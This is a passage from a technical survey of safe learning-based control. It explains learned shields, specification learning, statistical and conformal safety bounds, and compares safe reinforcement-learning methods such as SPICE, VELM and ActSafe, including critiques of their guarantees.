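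One example is a scheduler that assigns tasks to two processors and must never give a task to a busy one. The method learned from a single plant that the scheduler may use a processor unless the processor signals that it is busy. In a second plant, the processors gave this signal only after an overload, so the controller failed. The method then learned a new condition about which processor could cause an overload at the next step.

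To learn the conditions, the algorithm solves the ordinary safety game for each example plant. The solution shows the situations in which each output is correct. A second program then looks for a small formula in *computation tree logic* that separates the correct cases from the incorrect ones. This logic can express what happens in all possible futures or in at least one of them.

The resulting controller is provably correct for every plant used in learning. For a new plant, the algorithm checks the controller against the plant's full model and, if the check fails, adds the plant to the examples and learns again. The final controller is therefore proven correct for each plant for which a safe controller exists. But the method needs a complete finite model of every plant, so it learns which decisions carry over between known systems and does not solve the problem of an unknown system.

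In one test, a robot had to avoid obstacles on a grid. The method learned its conditions from a single 2 × 2 grid. It then found controllers for larger grids more than ten times faster than either standard synthesis or an earlier method that computes the conditions exactly. On a benchmark about granting and cancelling requests, it was up to eight times faster than standard synthesis.

### Learning the specification from traces

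In *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) learn a specification instead of a dynamics model. *GR(1)* (generalised reactivity of rank 1) is a class of LTL formulas which state that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system must satisfy certain guarantees. The assumptions and guarantees can both include conditions that hold at the start, always, or infinitely often. Synthesis for GR(1) takes time polynomial in the number of positions in the game, but that number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

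The tool GR1MINE takes traces of good and bad behaviour and uses a solver to search for a formula, trying the simplest formulas first. Every good trace that satisfies the formula's assumptions must also satisfy its guarantees, and every bad trace must satisfy the assumptions but violate a guarantee.

Kouteili and colleagues gave GR1MINE 20 good and 20 bad six-step traces for each benchmark, with a time limit of three minutes. It found a formula for all 60 benchmarks that came from GR(1) specifications, while ATLAS, a general LTL learner, found one for 33. For 60 benchmarks from other LTL specifications, GR1MINE found a formula for 38 and ATLAS for 18. All of GR1MINE's formulas were realisable, but 12 of the 51 from ATLAS were not.

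The formula provably separates the 40 traces, but it may differ from the specification that produced them. If none of an arbiter's bad traces contains two grants at once, the formula need not forbid this, and a controller that provably satisfies the formula may still do it. An engineer can avoid this by writing the safety condition by hand and learning only the assumptions about the environment. But a false assumption is also dangerous. If the learned assumption is that the two processes never make requests at the same time, the formula allows the arbiter to do anything once they do, including issuing two grants at once.

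## Statistical guarantees from sampled data

The finite models and specifications in the previous section came from traces, with no bound on how often a new run might contradict them. Statistical methods can provide one if the traces are a random sample of the runs the machine will make. The guarantee is usually that, with confidence 1 − β over the data, the probability of failure on a future run is at most δ. Here β is the chance of drawing a misleading sample, in which case the bound δ may be false.

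### Counting clean runs

Suppose an engineer fixes a controller, makes N independent runs from random starting states and sees no violation. If each run had a probability δ of failing, N clean runs would have probability (1 − δ)^N, which is at most e^(−δN). This equals β when δ = ln(1/β)/N, and any larger δ would make the clean record less likely than β. So with confidence 1 − β,

δ ≤ ln(1/β)/N.

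With 1,000 clean runs and 95 per cent confidence, the bound δ is about 0.3 per cent. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent for the same δ takes only 2.3 times as many runs, while cutting δ to a tenth at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

The bound requires no knowledge of the dynamics, but future runs must come from the same distribution as the tests, with the same controller, length and mix of starting states and roads. The engineer must also choose the controller before the tests. If the engineer tries 100 controllers on the same 1,000 situations and keeps one that passes, it may have passed by luck. Dividing β by 100 corrects for this and raises the bound to 0.76 per cent. This correction does not work for a controller with adjustable real-valued parameters, because there are infinitely many possible controllers.

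### The scenario approach

The *scenario approach* covers infinitely many candidates when the design problem is convex. The engineer draws N samples, called scenarios, and picks the best design that meets the safety condition on all of them. With d design variables, at most d of the samples would change the solution if removed individually.

In the car example, suppose the design is a single number, the gap at which braking begins. The engineer measures the stopping distance from 12 m/s in 1,000 random conditions and picks the smallest gap that would have been enough every time. The longest stop alone determines this gap, so the bound is the same as for clean runs. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.3 per cent of new stops need a larger gap.

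With d variables, the condition becomes

Σ C(N, i) δ^i (1 − δ)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

The left-hand side is the chance of fewer than d failures in N runs that each fail with probability δ. Optimising ten variables on 1,000 samples therefore gives the same bound on δ as seeing nine failures in 1,000 tests of a fixed controller, about 1.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A simpler formula that Samari and colleagues quote, N ≥ (2/δ)(ln(1/β) + d), gives 2.6 per cent. The number of state variables affects both bounds only through d. A polynomial certificate of degree 4 has 15 coefficients for two state variables and 210 for six.

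The bound's meaning depends on what the engineer samples. For a barrier certificate, the samples are often single states paired with their observed next states. The barrier conditions then hold except on a fraction δ of the state space, but every trajectory might pass through that part. Samari and colleagues warn that such a guarantee can leave rare but critical violations.

### Comparison with Lipschitz and structural guarantees

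The three classes of guarantee in the survey by Samari and colleagues differ in the data they need and in what remains uncertain:

| Class | Data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | independent random samples, normally each from its own run | holds except with probability δ, with confidence 1 − β |
| Lipschitz continuity | a grid over all states and inputs, or independent random samples | no exceptions; certain with a grid, with confidence 1 − β for random samples |
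| Structure, such as a known form of the equations | often a single trajectory | certain if the system has no randomness and any measurement noise has a known bound |

For a Lipschitz guarantee, the engineer solves the same sampled problem, then checks whether the worst sample satisfies the condition by at least L times the distance to the farthest unsampled state. If it does not, the engineer needs more samples or another design.

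Statistical methods assume the least about the system, but they need independent runs, which are hard to collect on a real machine. Samari and colleagues therefore think these methods, too, are suitable mainly for simulators.

### How errors accumulate over a run

Many methods bound the error of a single step. Suppose that at each step, whatever happened before, the real next state falls outside the model's predicted set with probability at most δ. A controller that is safe for every predicted state then keeps the system safe for H steps with probability at least

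(1 − δ)^H.

With δ = 0.01, this is 95 per cent for 5 steps and 13 per cent for 200. To keep the total failure probability under 1 per cent over 200 steps, δ must be about 0.01/200 = 0.00005. Showing that δ is this small at 95 per cent confidence takes about 60,000 independent clean steps. Testing whole runs takes as much data, since 300 clean runs of 200 steps also bound the failure probability at 1 per cent. The whole-run test needs no assumption about how errors at different steps are related, but it applies only to the controller tested.

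For any fixed δ above zero, the guarantee tends to zero as H grows, which fits the earlier theorem on learning "always" conditions.

### Known dynamics with unknown disturbances

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, 2026) apply the scenario approach to systems x⁺ = f(x, d), where f is known but the distribution of the random disturbance d is not. They look for a polynomial h that is at most zero outside the safe region and keeps at least 99 per cent of its value in each step from any safe state. The states where h is positive form the certified set.

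h must satisfy the step condition at every safe state under each sampled disturbance. With probability at least 1 − δ, it therefore also satisfies the condition at every safe state under a new disturbance. Disturbances at different steps are independent, so the condition holds at all H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H.

Their first example has two state variables and uses δ = 0.01 and a confidence of 99.9 per cent. For a polynomial of degree 4, the simple formula requires 4,382 samples. The certified set filled 65 per cent of the safe region, and the probability of staying safe for five steps was at least 95 per cent. The calculation took 463 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for δ = 0.05, because a smaller δ requires more samples and each sample adds a constraint. A 99 per cent guarantee over 200 steps would need about 880,000 samples.

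A worst-case method, which guards against every possible disturbance, found no certificate of degree 4 for this system. With degree 8, it certified 45 per cent of the region, though that guarantee has no time limit. The worst-case method found certificates for three of the ten examples and the sampled method for seven, including one with six state variables.

Wu and colleagues compare two other statistical tools:

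- The *VC dimension* measures how many different patterns of success and failure a family of functions can produce. It also covers certificates that are not linear in their coefficients, but the first example would need about 66,000 samples, and the guarantee holds for one step from one state chosen in advance.
- *Rademacher complexity* measures how well a family of functions can fit random noise. Wu and colleagues use it with a certificate that has to satisfy its step condition only on average over the disturbances. This gave a bound for a jet-engine model on which the scenario method certified nothing even with δ = 0.99, but again only for one step.

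These results verify a system with known equations. Wu and colleagues leave unknown dynamics to future work.

### Gaussian processes and interval probabilities

When the dynamics are unknown, the engineer needs a bound on the model's error at every state. Hashimoto and colleagues built a finite model using *Gaussian process regression*, which treats the unknown function as random. The function's values at different points are jointly normal, and a *kernel* sets how strongly they are correlated.

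Suppose the car's deceleration is 6u plus an unknown correction with mean zero and standard deviation 1 m/s². Let the corrections at two pedal positions a distance r apart have correlation

ρ = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where the *length scale* ℓ sets how slowly the correction varies. An exact test at u = 0.3 finds a correction of zero. The prediction elsewhere is then still 6u, with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²).

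With ℓ = 0.2, the test provides almost no information about full pedal. A margin of three standard deviations gives a deceleration between 3 and 9 m/s², which includes the wet road's 4 m/s². With ℓ = 1, the standard deviation at full pedal is 0.62 and the range is 4.1 to 7.9 m/s², which excludes the wet road's value. The same data can therefore give a safe or an unsafe bound, depending on which kernel the engineer chooses.

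At any single state, the true value lies within three standard deviations of the Gaussian process's mean in 99.7 per cent of cases. A bound that holds for all states at once needs a larger multiplier, and the theorems that supply one assume that the true function suits the kernel. The time needed for exact calculations grows with the cube of the number of samples. A common shortcut replaces the process with a fixed number of random sine and cosine functions, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this usually underestimates the uncertainty.

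For finite models, an *interval Markov decision process* gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of one estimate. If an input is tried 1,000 times independently in a cell without a crash, its crash probability there is between 0 and 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A program calculates the guaranteed probability of staying safe by working backwards from the last step. For each cell, it picks the best input, assuming the most harmful probabilities within the ranges. If every safe cell has an input with a crash probability of at most 0.3 per cent, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 97 per cent for 10 steps and 55 per cent for 200.

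This would correct the main weakness of the shields that Tappler and colleagues learned, which relied on single estimates. But each combination of cell and input needs its own samples, and β must be divided among the combinations. With 1,000 cells and 10 inputs, the 0.3 per cent bound requires about 4,100 samples for each combination, or 41 million in total. When the cells come from a continuous system, the ranges must also account for the state's position within its cell.

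### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* bounds a model's error without assumptions about the model or the form of the error's distribution. The engineer collects n errors on calibration data that played no part in training, and sorts them. If the next error is *exchangeable* with these, meaning that every order of the n + 1 errors is equally likely, it has the same chance of taking any rank. It is therefore at most the k-th smallest calibration error with probability at least 1 − α, where

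k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 99 calibration errors and α = 0.1, k is 90.

Using the largest one-step error in a whole run as each error avoids adding up failure probabilities across steps. For example, the certificate for the scalar model x⁺ = 1.25x + u with the controller u = −0.5x holds for errors of up to 0.25. If the 90th smallest of the largest errors from 99 runs is 0.2, a new run of the same length stays safe with probability at least 90 per cent.

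This probability averages over both the calibration data and the new run. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version with a separate confidence level. For 1,000 calibration runs, α = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, this version uses the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st.

Guaranteeing a very small failure probability still requires a lot of data. With n errors, α cannot be below 1/(n + 1), so the per-step α of 0.00005 requires at least 19,999 calibration steps, even in the weaker version. Researchers have nevertheless used conformal bounds on flying robots (covered in a later section).

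### Planning from camera images

A robot that sees only camera images isn't given state variables, so *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) learns them. One network compresses each image into a few numbers, which together with their latest changes form a *latent state* of 10 or 24 numbers. A second network predicts the next latent state, and a third scores whether a latent state violates the safety condition. The third network learns from images that a simulator has labelled safe or unsafe.

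They then use conformal prediction three times:

- to enclose the prediction error in an ellipsoid;
- to mark out the region of latent states that the calibration data cover;
- to set a threshold for the safety score that few unsafe images exceed.

The planner, SLS², applies tube control to the latent states and chooses the path and the feedback rule together. The tube must stay inside the familiar region and above the safety threshold. If the permitted failure probability for a plan of T steps is δ, each step is allowed δ/T.

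Nath and colleagues tested three simulated tasks, each from about 35 random starts. A two-joint arm had to avoid a range of angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope past an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of runs that stayed safe.

| Planner | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLS² | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Same constraints, no tube | 100 | 31 | 69 |
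| No tube or familiar region | 100 | 25 | 78 |
| Learned safety filter on the latent state | 100 | 0 | 37 |
| No safety constraint | 0 | 0 | 54 |

The tube made a large difference on two tasks, but it reduced performance on the rope task, where SLS² reached the goal in 89 per cent of runs. Because there were so few runs, the upper bound on the failure probability, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 8 per cent for the arm and rope and 17 per cent for the cube.

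The theorem provides much weaker support. The experiments allowed a failure probability of 0.1 for the arm and cube and 0.4 for the rope, with plans of 5 to 10 steps. Even if these figures apply to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60 per cent probability that the rope's latent state stays in the tube over ten steps. The planner also replans after every step, and the theorem does not cover a sequence of plans. Errors in the safety score add further risk.

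The theorem also assumes that errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The calibration sets contain between 80,000 and 200,000 transitions, but neighbouring transitions in a recording are not independent. The main text describes this data as held out, but according to the appendix, it comes from the same expert runs as the training data. If the calibration and training data overlap, the measured errors are too small. In the cube task, the arm tended to lift the cube too high unless the planner prevented it, so the safe plans differed from the behaviour the model had learned.

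### Margins that adapt during learning

A controller that is still learning keeps changing both its model and its behaviour, so old errors are not exchangeable with new ones. *Adaptive conformal prediction* adjusts the margin as it goes. If the target miss rate is α and the current setting is α_k, the next setting is

α_(k+1) = α_k + c(α − e_k),

where e_k is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and c is a step size. A miss lowers the setting, which widens the next margin. Adding up these updates shows that the fraction of misses over K steps differs from α by (α_1 − α_(K+1))/(cK), which shrinks towards zero however the errors arise.

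Zhou and colleagues add such a margin to a barrier condition. Their model combines a rough physical model with a learned correction in which the input enters linearly. This makes finding the nearest safe input a convex problem, which took about 0.4 milliseconds to solve, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 milliseconds for a model without this structure. They simulated a cart balancing a pole, with wrong values for the masses and the pole's length, and a quadrotor with the wrong mass and an unmodelled wind. The target miss rate was 0.02.

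In 100 experiments on each platform, the system stayed safe throughout training in 100 per cent of cart runs and 98 per cent of quadrotor runs. With the barrier condition but no conformal margin, it stayed safe in 19 per cent of cart runs and no quadrotor runs.

Zhou and colleagues write that these results stay within the failure probability of 0.02, but that figure applies to a single step, while the results cover whole experiments. If every miss caused a violation, and misses were independent, only about 2 per cent of 200-step runs would stay safe. The controller did much better because a miss need not cause a violation when the state is well inside the safe set. Their theorem gives a probability of at least 1 − α at each step, but adaptive updating does not provide this. Adaptive updating controls only the average miss rate over time, so all the misses could come at the most dangerous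 moments. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues likewise write that adaptive methods generally give no probabilistic guarantee for control.

### How a new controller invalidates the samples

Changing the controller also undermines bounds based on recorded errors, including ordinary conformal bounds. As in the wet-road example, the new controller may rely on hard braking, which the recorded drives never included and for which the model's error is much larger. The problem is circular because the margin determines the controller, the controller determines which states the system visits, and those states determine the required margin.

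Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which this turns a safe system into one that always fails. The state x starts at a random value between 0 and 1 and must never fall below 0. The real system is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, but the model is ẋ = u, in which the input moves x in the opposite direction.

1. The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3. The real state rises, so every run is safe.
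2. Over two seconds, the largest model error is at most 1.34 in 90 per cent of runs, and the engineer uses this as the margin.
3. The new controller makes the model's velocity at least 1.34 − 0.5x, so u is at least 0.84 whenever x is between 0 and 1.
4. In the real system this input pushes x down, and every run that starts above zero leaves the safe set within 1.2 seconds.

While the state is in the starting range, the error under the new controller is at least 2.5, nearly twice the margin. A larger margin would only push the state out faster. More calibration runs would not help either, because they would only measure the error under the old controller more precisely.

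Wu and colleagues avoid this problem because the disturbances they sample have the same distribution in every state and under every controller. But a model's prediction error usually depends on both the state and the controller.

### Restoring the guarantee

The simplest remedy is to freeze the new controller and test it on fresh runs. This requires the fewest assumptions, but the engineer has to run the controller before knowing whether it is safe. Other methods are designed to give a guarantee before the controller runs.

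Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the controller in small stages. In each episode they collect runs under the current controller, which uses margin r, and compute the conformal error bound q. The next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the largest error in a run can change per unit change in the margin. With r = 1, q = 0.6 and κ = 0.2, the next margin is 0.67 instead of 0.6. The method builds on *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), which treats the same problem for a robot whose surroundings react to it, as pedestrians react to a car.

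To calculate κ, the engineer needs Lipschitz constants for the real system, the model and the controller, so the statistical guarantee again depends on an assumption about unvisited states. The calculated κ grows exponentially with the length of the run, but the proof that the margins settle near a fixed value requires κ to be below one third. The method does not require a guarantee for the first controller, so the initial runs may be unsafe.

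Another approach, used in *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026), is to weight the calibration data so that samples near a planned state and input have more influence on the error bound there. A sample's weight falls exponentially with its distance, while the unknown error at the planned point has weight 1 and is treated as infinite. Suppose the weight halves with each unit of distance. If 1,000 samples are all one unit away, the unknown error has 0.2 per cent of the total weight and the bound is finite. If they are all ten units away, it has about half, so the method cannot give a finite bound that holds with 90 per cent probability, and the planner cannot rely on the model there.

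The guaranteed probability is 1 − α minus a term for the difference between the calibration errors and the new error. Srinivasan and colleagues add these losses over all the steps of a plan, along with a loss for the width of the tube, and account separately for repeated planning. They report that their planner was safer than planners with a fixed error bound or no error bound, for a simulated car and a quadcopter with 12 state variables. But the difference term depends on errors in places without data, so the engineer cannot calculate the final probability without further assumptions.

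In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli collect data only under controllers they have already certified as safe. They start with one controller known to be safe and learn how the distribution of states depends on the controller's parameters. They certify a new controller if a lower confidence bound on its safety is high enough. For the next experiment, they use the certified controller whose outcome is most uncertain, so that the certified set can gradually grow.

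This approach assumes that the distribution changes smoothly with the controller's parameters, and the engineer has to know how smoothly. Brogat-Motte and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations on a simulated moving object, with permitted failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. Their safety condition applies to each moment separately, so a controller can meet the 0.1 limit even if almost every run leaves the safe region at some point, as long as the probability of being outside it at any given moment is no more than 0.1.

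## Simulation experiments on safety during learning

Many reinforcement-learning researchers let an agent learn in a simulator and count how often it violates the safety condition, rather than bounding the probability of failure in advance. The agent records transitions, fits a dynamics model to them and trains a controller on the model. It then collects more data by running the controller with a shield computed from the same model. The simulator stands in for the real system, so the agent is not given its equations, although the researchers know them.

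### Two causes of violations

Such a shield can fail because its model is wrong, as on the wet road. It can also allow an action that is unsafe even under the model, because its prediction horizon is too short or its calculations are too imprecise.

Suppose a car is closing on the one in front at 12 m/s, and the shield has an exact model of the car, whose full braking gives 4 m/s². The shield allows an action if some sequence of inputs would keep the gap at 5 metres or more for three one-second steps. At a gap of 33 metres it lets the car coast, because coasting for one second and then braking fully would take the gap to 21, 11 and 5 metres. But the car would still be closing at 4 m/s, and the next step would take the gap to 3 metres even under full braking. After the first second of coasting, the car needs a gap of 23 metres to stay above the 5-metre limit and has only 21, so the violation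 is already unavoidable. Looking one step further ahead would have prevented this, but more data would not, because the model was already exact.

### REVEL, CRABS and SPICE

In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) used proofs to exclude actions that are unsafe under the model. Their system, REVEL, uses a worst-case model built by hand for each task, with piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics, instead of learning one. A neural network proposes actions, and a piecewise linear controller with a proven invariant set takes over when an action could lead out of that set. Training alternates between improving the network and fitting a new piecewise linear controller that imitates it and is provably safe. They did not verify the network itself, because existing tools could not verify a single network from their benchmarks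 within half an hour.

In simulation, two learning algorithms without proofs of safety each violated the safety condition in eight of ten tasks. One of them, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), is designed to limit violations but averaged 9,906 violations per run on a pendulum task. On four tasks, REVEL earned more reward when it updated its shield during training than when the shield was fixed. In eight of the ten tasks, REVEL spent most of its time computing shields, which took nearly eight hours in the slowest task.

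Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, also learned the model. Their system, CRABS, starts from a controller known to be safe and alternates between training a model, a barrier certificate and a controller. The model is an ensemble of neural networks, and the certificate must hold for the next state that each network predicts. A search program looks for states where the certificate fails, and training corrects these failures. The search can miss violations. The ensemble also makes only finitely many predictions, which will seldom include the exact next state, so the inclusion argument does not apply. Luo and Ma state that they do not aim for a formal guarantee.

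Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four pendulum and cart-pole tasks, three of which reward the agent for approaching the unsafe states. In four runs of each task CRABS had no violations, while earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe episodes even on the simple pendulum. A variant with a handmade certificate had many violations, so learning the certificate mattered. They chose tasks with only two to four state variables to avoid confusing a failure to learn the model with a failure to stay safe under it, and they found that larger systems need much more data for an accurate model.

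*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) introduced SPICE, which needs neither a handmade model nor a safe initial controller. SPICE fits a piecewise linear model, then approximates that model near the current state with a linear one that has an error bound. It then calculates the *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition on the next few inputs that guarantees safety.

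In their example, a car's speed v must not exceed 1 and changes by v⁺ = v + 0.1a + ε, where a is the chosen acceleration and ε is at most 0.01 in size. If v is now 0.9, the conditions for two safe steps under the worst noise are

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

If the agent proposes a₀ = 1, the shield picks the nearest a₀ for which some a₁ satisfies both conditions. That value is 0.9 if the car can brake in the second step. If accelerations cannot be negative, it is 0.8, which is the paper's answer.

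The table gives the number of violations during training on the eight tasks in which any occurred. CSC-MBPO is a similar system whose shield uses a neural network to predict long-term risk.

| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, two dimensions | 286 | 37 | 31 |
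| Obstacle beside the path | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle in the path | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, two dimensions | 103 | 64 | 41 |

In the SPICE paper, Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had 73 per cent fewer violations than CSC-MBPO, based on the geometric mean of the ratios. Almost all of this reduction comes from two tasks, the mountain car and the obstacle beside the path. Without them, the same calculation gives a reduction of 8 per cent.

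The SPICE paper says that SPICE can break the condition only when its model is wrong. But the paper's theorem assumes that the linear approximation always contains the model's prediction, and it covers only a short horizon. A shield with a short horizon can run out of safe actions even if its model is exact, as in the example of the coasting car. The paper also suggests the linear approximation and the short horizon as reasons why SPICE did worse than CSC-MBPO on three tasks.

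### How VELM works

Wang and Zhu, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, introduced VELM in 2024 to check actions over the whole length of a task. The system repeats six steps:

1. **Fit equations.** *Symbolic regression* searches for a formula f that fits the recorded transitions. It can use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, variables and constants.
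2. **Add an error interval.** The model allows every next state within ε of f(x, u), where ε is the largest error on any recorded transition.
3. **Train a neural controller** on this model with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
4. **Approximate it by a linear controller** u = K_t x + b_t, with separate coefficients for each time step t.
5. **Verify the linear controller.** A program encloses the states it can reach at each step in sets S₀, S₁, …, S_H, all of which must be safe.
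6. **Collect data** with the neural controller behind a shield made from these sets.

One of the test systems is CartPole, a cart that moves from side to side to balance a pole. Let θ be the pole's angle from the vertical, ω its angular velocity and s the cart's speed. For time steps of 0.02 seconds, the regression found θ⁺ = θ + 0.02ω and

ω⁺ = ω − [0.029u + (0.001s + 0.002ω² + 0.001ω − 0.02) sin θ] cos θ + 0.3 cos(θ − 1.58).

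The last term describes gravity. It nearly equals 0.3 sin θ because 1.58 is close to π/2, so a pole that leans further falls faster. Because the match is not exact, a motionless upright pole picks up about 0.003 radians per second in each step with these coefficients, although the true equations would leave it upright. The error interval has to cover such differences.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on each other, because a linear controller that imitates the network well may be unsafe. Wang and Zhu therefore measure how far the reachable sets extend into the unsafe region. The verifier gives no derivatives, so they change the controller's coefficients slightly at random in both directions and see which change reduces this distance. They raise the weight on safety until every reachable set is safe. The search has no time limit and can run forever if no suitable linear controller exists.

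At step t, the shield accepts the neural controller's action if every next state the model allows lies in one of the sets S₀ to S_(t+1). Otherwise it applies the linear controller. For the scalar model x⁺ = 1.25x + u with ε = 0.2, the linear controller u = −0.5x, and initial states between −0.2 and 0.2, the reachable sets extend to 0.35, 0.46 and 0.55 on either side of zero after one, two and three steps. At step 2, with x = 0.4, the network outputs u = 0.1, which could lead anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. All these values are safe, but some lie outside the sets, so the shield applies u = −0.2, and the next state lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The shield is stricter than necessary here because it has checked only the states that the linear controller can reach from the initial set.

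Because the sets cover the whole task, the shield can act early. In a cruise-control run, the car first accelerated towards the one in front. The shield sometimes intervened well before the end of the run so that a later crash could still be avoided. Without the shield, the neural controller braked too late and crashed.

### VELM's results

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated benchmarks with five random seeds each. The benchmarks include a pendulum, cruise control, robots that avoid obstacles, three versions of CartPole and a molecular network with seven state variables. The baselines were SPICE, SAC without any safety mechanism, and MBPPO-Lagrangian, which penalises violations predicted by a learned model but has no shield. Wang and Zhu left out CRABS because it completed only about ten episodes a day, so VELM was not compared directly with the system that had zero reported violations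 on two of these CartPole tasks.

VELM had 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, and almost none once it had its first controller. VELM's reward was similar to that of unshielded SAC on every benchmark except the molecular network. Learning the model took about 9 per cent of the running time and building the shield took 28 per cent. The next table shows how often the two shields replaced the agent's action.

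| Benchmark | VELM | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| Cruise control | 23% | 78% |
| Obstacle beside the path | 11% | 70% |
| Obstacle in the path | 26% | 34% |
| CartPole | 12% | 81% |
| CartPole, rewarded for swinging | 1% | 78% |
| Molecular network | 49% | 79% |

Wang and Zhu attribute the difference to SPICE's linear approximation, which can cause needless interventions and miss real danger. SPICE never intervened on the pendulum, which is consistent with the 1,211 violations its developers had counted on a pendulum task.

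The 99.7 per cent is a single overall figure. Wang and Zhu show the violations on each benchmark only as curves and do not explain how they combined them into this figure. VELM differs from SPICE in its model, its horizon and its backup controller, and no experiment varies these one at a time. The result therefore supports the design as a whole but does not show how much of the improvement comes from a better model and how much from a more thorough check.

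### What VELM's guarantee requires

Wang and Zhu prove that if the real next state falls outside the model's interval with probability less than δ_M at every state and input, a shielded run is safe at step t with probability at least (1 − δ_M)^t. This is the same accumulation of errors as in the statistical methods. To keep the probability of failure below δ over H steps, the engineer needs

δ_M ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/H).

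The paper instead gives δ_M < 1 − (1 − δ)/exp(H), which does not follow from the theorem. For δ = 0.01 and H = 200, the correct limit is 0.00005, but the printed limit is so close to 1 that it would allow a model that is wrong at almost every step. The SPICE paper has a similar formula with exp(H − 1). These errors do not affect the theorems or the experiments, but an engineer who used the formulas to set a model's required accuracy would accept a useless model.

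Nothing in the method shows that δ_M is small. The largest error seen so far sets the error interval, and the next transition can exceed it. VELM also measures the errors on the same recordings it used to fit the equations, and each new controller can take the machine into new states. VELM refits the equations when it detects a transition outside the interval, but by then the machine has already made the unexpected move.

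The first controller is a random neural network that runs without a shield, because there is no model yet. Wang and Zhu's definition of safe exploration exempts this controller, and so does the SPICE paper's. Running it unshielded does no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine it could be the most dangerous part of the process. The guarantee also covers only the steps within an episode, so the pole may be about to fall when the episode ends.

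### ActSafe and limits on total cost

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) requires a safe start. To explore, it considers only controllers whose predicted total cost stays within a budget under every plausible model, and before each episode it picks the one expected to visit the states where the model is most uncertain. The new data rule out some models, which makes more controllers acceptable. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward.

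The theory assumes that the engineer knows some safe controllers and that the dynamics suit the kernel of a Gaussian process. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode, and after enough episodes the controller is nearly the best that such safe exploration can find. The bound on the number of episodes grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

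In simulation, As and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe that uses Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart-pole system. It incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average prediction and OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints, both incurred some. The two versions of ActSafe differ only in whether they allow for errors in the model, so the experiment isolates ignoring these errors as one cause of violations. ActSafe's margin for error also led it to earn less reward than the other two methods.

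A second version learned to steer a simulated robot from camera images, using an ensemble of neural networks as its model. On three navigation tasks with ten seeds each, it had a much lower safety cost than the earlier method LAMBDA and earned slightly less reward. For the first 200,000 of 5 million steps, it collected data without a safety requirement.

The budget was 25 for each episode of 1,000 steps. If each unsafe step counts as 1, a robot can be unsafe for 2.5 per cent of the time and still meet the requirement. Staying within this budget is therefore a much weaker result than meeting a global safety specification, which allows no unsafe steps.

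The systems covered so far differ in what they need at the start and how far ahead they check:

| System | Dynamics model | Start of learning | Horizon of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | built by hand | proven first controller | fixed by the task |
| CRABS | neural ensemble | safe first controller | unlimited, if the certificate is valid |
| SPICE | piecewise linear fit | unshielded first controller | about 5 steps |
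| VELM | fitted equations with an error interval | unshielded first controller | whole episode |
| ActSafe | Gaussian process or neural ensemble | safe first controllers, or an uncounted initial period | whole episode |

### Shields that plan a stop or choose a better replacement

A short horizon is enough if every plan ends in a state where the system can stay safely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to mobile robots. Its shield computes reachable sets directly from previously recorded trajectories and allows a plan only if these sets avoid all obstacles and the plan ends with the robot at rest. If the shield cannot repair an unsafe plan, the robot carries out the stop from the previous plan. Such a shield would not have let the car coast at 33 metres, because no plan that began by coasting could have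 ended safely.

Selim and colleagues also train neural networks to predict the robot's surroundings while it learns, but they use these networks only to propose plans, so a poor prediction can make the robot less efficient without weakening the safety check. Unlike the theorem-proved shields, their shield needs no expert proof, but its guarantee requires an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant, a known bound on the noise, and stationary obstacles that the robot senses perfectly. In simulations of a wheeled robot, a quadrotor, a point mass and a six-rotor aircraft in wind, the method outperformed other safe-learning methods.

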